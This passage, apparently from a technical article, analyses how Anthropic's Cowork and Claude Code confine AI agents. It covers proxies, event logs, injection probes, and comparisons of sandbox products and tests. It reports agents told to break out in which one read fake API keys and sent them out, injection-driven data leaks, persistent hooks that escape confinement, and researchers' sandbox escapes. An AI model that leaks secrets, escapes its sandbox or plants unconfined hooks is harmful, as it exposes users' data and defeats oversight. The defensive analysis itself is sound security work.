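Anthropic fixed the flaw by putting a proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect traffic to the Anthropic API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. Anthropic couldn't easily do this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

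The destination rule was therefore incomplete without inspection. This check is still enforcement because it applies a fixed rule, as does the comparison of recipients that could have stopped the fake Postmark server.

The check was simple because Anthropic runs both Cowork and the service it connects to, so it knows which credentials belong there. Anyone who allows a file-sharing site would need another rule for it. If the agent legitimately uploads files there with the user's own account, checking the credentials won't show that it has uploaded the wrong file.

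Anthropic also concludes from the leak that it is better to rely on mature components, since the virtual machine software and system-call filters held while a proxy the company had written itself failed. The advice is sound, but the repair is also custom software, and it runs inside the virtual machine it helps to confine. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine, and the proxy is presumably not one of them.

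Even a perfect network rule would not protect the selected folder from damage. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option stops an agent from deleting the user's files, but the agent could still overwrite their contents.

### What security software could no longer see

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The isolation that contained the agent also kept the EDR software out, so the whole virtual machine appeared as one opaque process.

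Anthropic's remedy was a log of events that administrators can retrieve afterwards, though the company concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. According to Anthropic's instructions, Cowork exports no events until an administrator sets up a destination for them.

Access to records has improved since then. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still said that the company's Compliance API, which gives customers records of their employees' use of Claude, didn't include Cowork. A later version of Anthropic's help page says it does. In October, the security company TrendAI began showing prompts, responses and tool calls from Claude Code and Cowork alongside its data on computers and networks (Veloso, 2026, *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams*).

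These records let a security team see the messages again, but not the processes, and according to the later help page, EDR software still can't inspect the virtual machine. As with the document converter, if the agent runs a script, the team may find the command in the records without learning which files the script opened.

The loss of live monitoring matters most for the folder the user shares with the agent, because the virtual machine is designed to protect the rest of the computer but can't protect files the agent is allowed to change.

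### Local tool servers outside the machine

Running everything inside the virtual machine proved impractical. If it failed to start, Cowork couldn't tell the user what was wrong. So Anthropic moved the agent's main loop, which handles the conversation and chooses actions, onto the user's computer. Shell commands and code written by Claude still run in the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the machine because they were harder to audit there, updates to the machine broke software they depended on, and some of them needed programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Cowork now treats a local tool server like any other software a user might install. Administrators decide which servers to allow, and on managed computers they can disable local servers and desktop extensions altogether.

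The virtual machine thus confines code that Claude writes, but a tool server written by a stranger runs outside it. Anthropic points out that users can inspect a local tool's code and pin its version, which they can't do with a remote tool. This helps only users who do it, and a pinned version can itself be malicious, as in the Postmark case.

The three reasons are also stronger objections to putting every server in Cowork's virtual machine than to confining servers at all. AgentBound, for example, gives each server its own container. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies operating-system limits to a whole process, can also wrap a standalone tool server. An administrator could let a database server reach its database and little else. But each server needs its own rules, and Anthropic's design leaves the administrator to write and maintain them.

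### Checking what tools return

Confining a tool doesn't make the data it fetches safe to read. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and then load a project description containing hostile instructions into the model's context. Anthropic argues that this text needs inspection before the model reads it. If the instructions get the agent to leak data, the log shows a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

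The argument about logs is slightly overstated. In the Pacman demonstration, a complete log would have contained the owner's salary in the arguments of the last call. But the pull request would have been public on GitHub before anyone read the log, so the case for checking earlier still holds.

Claude Code and Cowork route tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results, for example with a small, fast model. In auto mode, a classifier that Anthropic calls a probe scans web pages, files, command output and replies from tool servers. When it detects a possible injection, it adds a warning to the model's context and leaves the suspicious text in place. The wrapper from Trail of Bits can instead quarantine a suspicious reply. A warning makes a false alarm less disruptive, but it works only if the model acts on it.

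The probe and the action classifier receive different inputs. Hostile text must change what the agent does, either without triggering the probe's warning or despite it. The resulting action must then pass the classifier, which doesn't receive the hostile text. An attack can still succeed if the action looks like something the user would have wanted.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. That left very few attacks for the probe and the classifier to stop, so the test can't show how much the probe contributes.

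On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try, but in 5% to 6% of cases when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. A public web page or issue tracker gives an attacker many tries, which is a good reason to keep file and network limits as a backup to inspection.

### Comparing sandboxes

The options in Anthropic's documentation differ mainly in how much of Claude Code they enclose:

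| Option | Confines shell commands | Confines local tool servers and hooks | Separate kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Yes | No | No |
| Sandbox runtime | Yes | Yes | No |
| Container | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virtual machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's cloud sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Anthropic's machines |

The documentation calls auto mode's classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It advises users who skip all approvals to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. The built-in sandbox isn't enough for unattended work, but it is the only option Claude Code itself can enforce across an organisation.

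In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes. The company created a test project with fake API keys, put other fake secrets outside the project folder, and told agents to break out. It turned off approvals so that the test measured only the sandboxes.

| Sandbox | What held | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Limits on writing files and gaining extra rights | The agent read the keys and sent them to an outside host |
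| nono | Kernel-level isolation of the process | On Linux, it couldn't block one file inside a permitted folder |
| OMAC | Limits on the keys, outside files and the network | No specific failure reported |
| TNG's container | Limits on the keys, the user's files and the network | The agent could delete the container's own files |

TNG developed both OMAC and the container, so their good results need independent confirmation. OMAC also builds its policy through interactive prompts, which could bring back the fatigue that led Anthropic to add a sandbox. TNG counts the deleted container files as a weakness, but the disposable container served its purpose because the user's computer was untouched.

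The result for Claude Code conflicts with Anthropic's statement that its sandbox denies network access by default. TNG doesn't give the cause, but turning off approvals may explain the conflict if Claude Code then allowed connections it would normally have asked the user to approve. Anyone who relies on the network limit should test it in the mode they plan to use.

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. These products isolate agents in different ways, so the right choice depends on the threat.

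nono asks the operating system to restrict an ordinary process. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) explains that the limits last for the life of the process. A newer feature gives each tool call its own narrower authority, because an agent with too many permissions remains dangerous inside a container or a small virtual machine. This addresses a limitation of AgentBound, whose permissions apply to a whole server.

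Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs, small virtual machines that start faster than ordinary ones. Microsandbox gives each sandbox its own kernel. The number of system calls that a product permits can be a misleading measure of its isolation. According to Vaughan (2026), Microsandbox has no system-call filter and relies on the virtual machine for isolation. In the comparison that Vaughan summarises, Microsandbox revealed no identifying details of the host computer, while Daytona, which shares the host's kernel, revealed ten.

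Nvidia's OpenShell mainly controls what an agent may do and where its data may go. Red Hat (2026) tested it alongside OpenShift sandboxed containers, which run inside virtual machines. OpenShell limited data leaks but didn't protect against attacks on the kernel, while the virtual machines protected against those attacks but didn't limit leaks. Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, therefore recommends using them together. Red Hat sells OpenShift, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its product, because any separate kernel makes escape harder but doesn't restrict which websites a program may contact.

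Developers can also keep the agent outside the sandbox and confine only the commands it runs. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes of this kind for Claude Code, Codex and the coding agent Pi. Every command runs in a Linux sandbox that can reach only the permitted folders and hosts. Cowork now separates the agent from its commands in a similar way, and in both designs the parts outside the sandbox need their own controls.

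Anthropic warns that if a confined session can change the files Claude Code loads its settings from, it can leave behind hooks or tool servers that run without confinement at the next launch. The sandbox runtime blocks writes to the riskiest of these files, and Anthropic recommends reviewing the remaining writable folders after unattended work.

Researchers also reported ways to escape Cowork's own sandbox in July 2026. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes one on Windows, which Anthropic doesn't consider a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Anthropic partially mitigated another on Mac.
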